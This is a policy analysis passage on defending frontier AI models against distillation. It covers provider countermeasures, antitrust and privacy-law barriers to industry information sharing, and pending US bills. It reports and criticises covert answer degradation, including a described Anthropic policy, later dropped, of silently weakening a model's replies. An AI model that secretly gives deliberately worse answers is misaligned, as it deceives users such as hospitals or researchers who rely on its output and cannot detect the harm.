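If a provider with 10 million honest accounts wrongly suspects one in a thousand, 10,000 customers will pay for answers it has deliberately made worse. Customers whose work resembles distillation are most at risk. A hospital group might open an account and immediately send 200,000 patient records through the same template to check for dangerous drug combinations. To the provider, this would look much like a campaign to collect training data. The hospital would complain within the hour if the provider closed its account, but it might not discover subtly altered answers until a patient was harmed.

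Safety researchers' automated queries can also look like distillation. If the provider altered the answers, the researchers would publish wrong results about a model that millions of people use.

Secrecy is meant to keep a distiller from learning it has been caught and opening another account, so that it wastes time and computing power on bad data. The case for it is weaker because distillers check the quality of what they collect. A well-funded developer that tests every batch of answers has a fair chance of noticing the change, while a small business that trusts its supplier has almost none, so secrecy could work better against small businesses than against the distillers it is meant for.

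Anthropic dropped a policy of secretly weakening some of its model's answers after an outcry from researchers. It had disclosed the policy in the June 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5, which Willison (2026) quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The model would be made less effective, without telling the user, on requests about building frontier models, such as the design of AI chips or training systems. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Willison, a software developer, objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow research that conflicts with Anthropic's goals.

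The same document said that Fable's interventions against distillation *would* be visible to the user. Three months later, the agencies recommended hiding such interventions. They may have thought the public would mind less if the targets were Chinese distillers, but the Fable limits also targeted a tiny share of traffic, and people objected because they couldn't tell whether theirs was included.

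A provider should probably give altered answers only when it already has enough evidence to close the account. The hospital would then be no more likely to get bad answers than to lose access, although bad answers could harm it far more. In doubtful cases, the provider can ask for an explanation, slow the account down or openly switch it to a weaker model. It should also disclose in its terms that it may alter answers, since American consumer law forbids deceptive business practices and a court might well find that altering answers is one.

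### Why companies hesitate to compare notes

Third, the agencies recommend that developers, cloud companies and routing services correlate the activity they see. Distillers split their requests among providers, so a shared warning could expose a pattern that no single company sees. It would also save other companies from having to discover the same activity themselves.

IAPS wrote in April that frontier developers were already sharing technical indicators of distillation on an ad hoc basis. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But its executive director, Chris Meserole, has testified that its members took a "fairly conservative approach" to even discussing how to identify distillation and had not discussed how to counter it, which he blamed on antitrust law.

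His testimony appears in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 article in which Schnabel and Crane argue for new legislation. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts seems very different from fixing prices, and Schnabel and Crane accept that the law presumably already allows some sharing of this kind, but in-house lawyers can't be sure how much. Lawfare similarly argues that the perception of risk alone can deter a cautious company.

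The government has made the uncertainty worse. In December 2024, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They told businesses to consult the statutes and case law instead, according to American Action Forum's *AI Algorithmic Pricing and Information Exchanges*, and did not begin asking the public about a replacement until February 2026.

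The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do with the information. If Anthropic warns Google about a network of accounts and Google investigates and bans them on its own judgement, a successful lawsuit seems unlikely. If the two agree in advance to refuse the same customers, they come closer to a boycott, which courts have long viewed with suspicion under antitrust law. Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate. Schnabel and Crane admit that competition and personal rivalries could limit cooperation too, and a statute would not remove OpenAI's reluctance to tell Anthropic about its weaknesses.

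The other legal obstacle is the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal privacy law that restricts what providers of communication and computing services can disclose about their customers. CNAS considers its application to industry-wide sharing unsettled. The Act's strictest limits cover the content of messages, which here would mean prompts and answers. It generally lets a provider give other records, such as names and payment details, to anyone except a government body. Anthropic could therefore find it easier to share a suspect's card details with Google than with the FBI.

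An exception lets a provider disclose content when necessary to protect its own "rights or property". This might allow OpenAI to disclose a distiller's prompts to protect GPT, but it is less clear that OpenAI could disclose them to help Google protect Gemini.

CNAS suggests that companies compare suspicious prompts without revealing them to each other by exchanging hashes, short codes computed from a piece of text that don't reveal the text itself. If OpenAI and Google both see the same suspicious template, their codes will match. Technology companies already use a similar system, through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, to find copies of terrorist videos. But a terrorist video is objectionable wherever it appears, while thousands of honest people may send identical prompts because they use the same coding tool or run the same public benchmark, so a match would justify a closer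 look but be weak grounds for a ban.

The Forum's membership also has gaps. Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, isn't a member, although the September advisory lists its Grok models among those that Chinese developers distilled. No start-ups or smaller developers are members either. CNAS also wants the Forum to admit American routing services such as OpenRouter for this purpose.

### The cybersecurity precedent and a new bill

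Companies once had the same antitrust worry about warning each other of hackers. In April 2014 the DOJ and FTC said jointly that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. They reasoned that such information was technical and limited, and did not involve sensitive commercial matters such as prices. But their statement couldn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments, so some companies were still reluctant to share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law in December 2015, provided that sharing certain threat information for cybersecurity purposes does not violate federal antitrust law.

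Distillation doesn't fit this law well, because a distiller generally uses the service as a customer would, without needing to break into a network. CNAS wants the DOJ and FTC to issue a new statement covering distillation, along with guidance that account details, network origins and hashed prompts fall within the existing exceptions to the Stored Communications Act. That would be quick and cheap but would have the same limits as the 2014 statement.

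The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would go further. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it on 23 July 2026. According to Just Security, the bill would protect companies from antitrust liability when they share information about six kinds of AI security risk or help one another address them. One of the six is the theft or weaponisation of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, including through distillation. Schnabel and Crane developed an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute. The institute also gave the sponsors input on the bill and supports it.

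A company that relied on the protection would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and *exclusively* to address a covered risk. It would also need internal controls on how it used what it learnt. These conditions would make the protection hard to abuse, but they might also make it difficult for companies to rely on. Anthropic, for example, has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to stop distillation, and a plaintiff would surely point that out. Companies also share warnings partly to find out who is behind a group of accounts, so they may not know at first whether the culprit is in China.

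The bill would also let companies coordinate delays in developing or releasing models, if they notify the DOJ first. The argument is that if several American companies have similar models, a Chinese developer needs access to only one of them, so limiting early access works only if all the companies do it. This is logical, but an agreement between competitors to hold back a product is the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent, and customers would have less choice and perhaps pay higher prices. The DOJ could ask a court to stop an abuse, but only if it recognised the abuse. Sharing warnings carries far less of this risk, and Congress could protect it separately.

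The protections that Schnabel and Crane describe concern only antitrust law. Companies would still have to work out what the Stored Communications Act allows.

### What the government has done so far

According to ASIS International, Kratsios promised in the April 2026 memorandum NSTM-4 to share information about foreign distillation campaigns with American companies and to help them coordinate. Most of this has not yet been put into practice.

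| Measure | What has happened | What is still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence for companies | The September advisory, with warning signs and named companies | Regular private warnings, if the agencies don't already give them |
| Antitrust guidance | A general inquiry, from February 2026 | Guidance on AI security; none had appeared by August |
| Antitrust protection in law | A bill, from July 2026 | Votes in both chambers |
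| Guidance on defending models | A bill, from October 2026 | Votes in both chambers, then the guidance |
| A centre for government and industry to share AI threat information | A proposal in the July 2025 AI Action Plan | The centre, which CNAS still described as a proposal in June 2026 |

Like H.R. 8283, both bills will lapse if they haven't become law when the current Congress ends.

The National Security Agency (NSA) could give AI companies information that they can't find out for themselves. Anthropic can see that 5,000 accounts behave alike, but it may not know that the reseller behind them works for a particular Chinese developer. CNAS proposes that the NSA pass on such connections without revealing how it learnt them. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already does this for defence contractors, largely with unclassified information. Keeping the information unclassified matters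 because few AI companies have staff with security clearances or rooms for reading secret documents. CNAS also suggests that the government sponsor a small number of clearances.

The October bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its sponsors are Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican. Harrigan told Johnson that America's rivals can stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, let American companies exhaust themselves, and then overtake them. Nobody has measured distillation well enough to support those figures, but voluntary standards are cheap enough to be worthwhile even if he is badly wrong.

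NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models. A good definition would be useful well beyond this bill, since companies, agencies and think tanks all use different ones. The standards would probably do little for Anthropic or OpenAI, which know more about the subject than NIST does. IAPS, which proposed a similar framework in April, expected it to mainly help smaller developers, cloud platforms and routing services that lack the expertise to defend themselves.

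The bill would also let NIST's director designate people or organisations as "entities of concern". This is an odd job for NIST, which mostly writes technical standards and has no intelligence service. To decide, for example, whether a company in Singapore works for one in Beijing, NIST would have to rely on the NSA or on the American companies that made the accusation.
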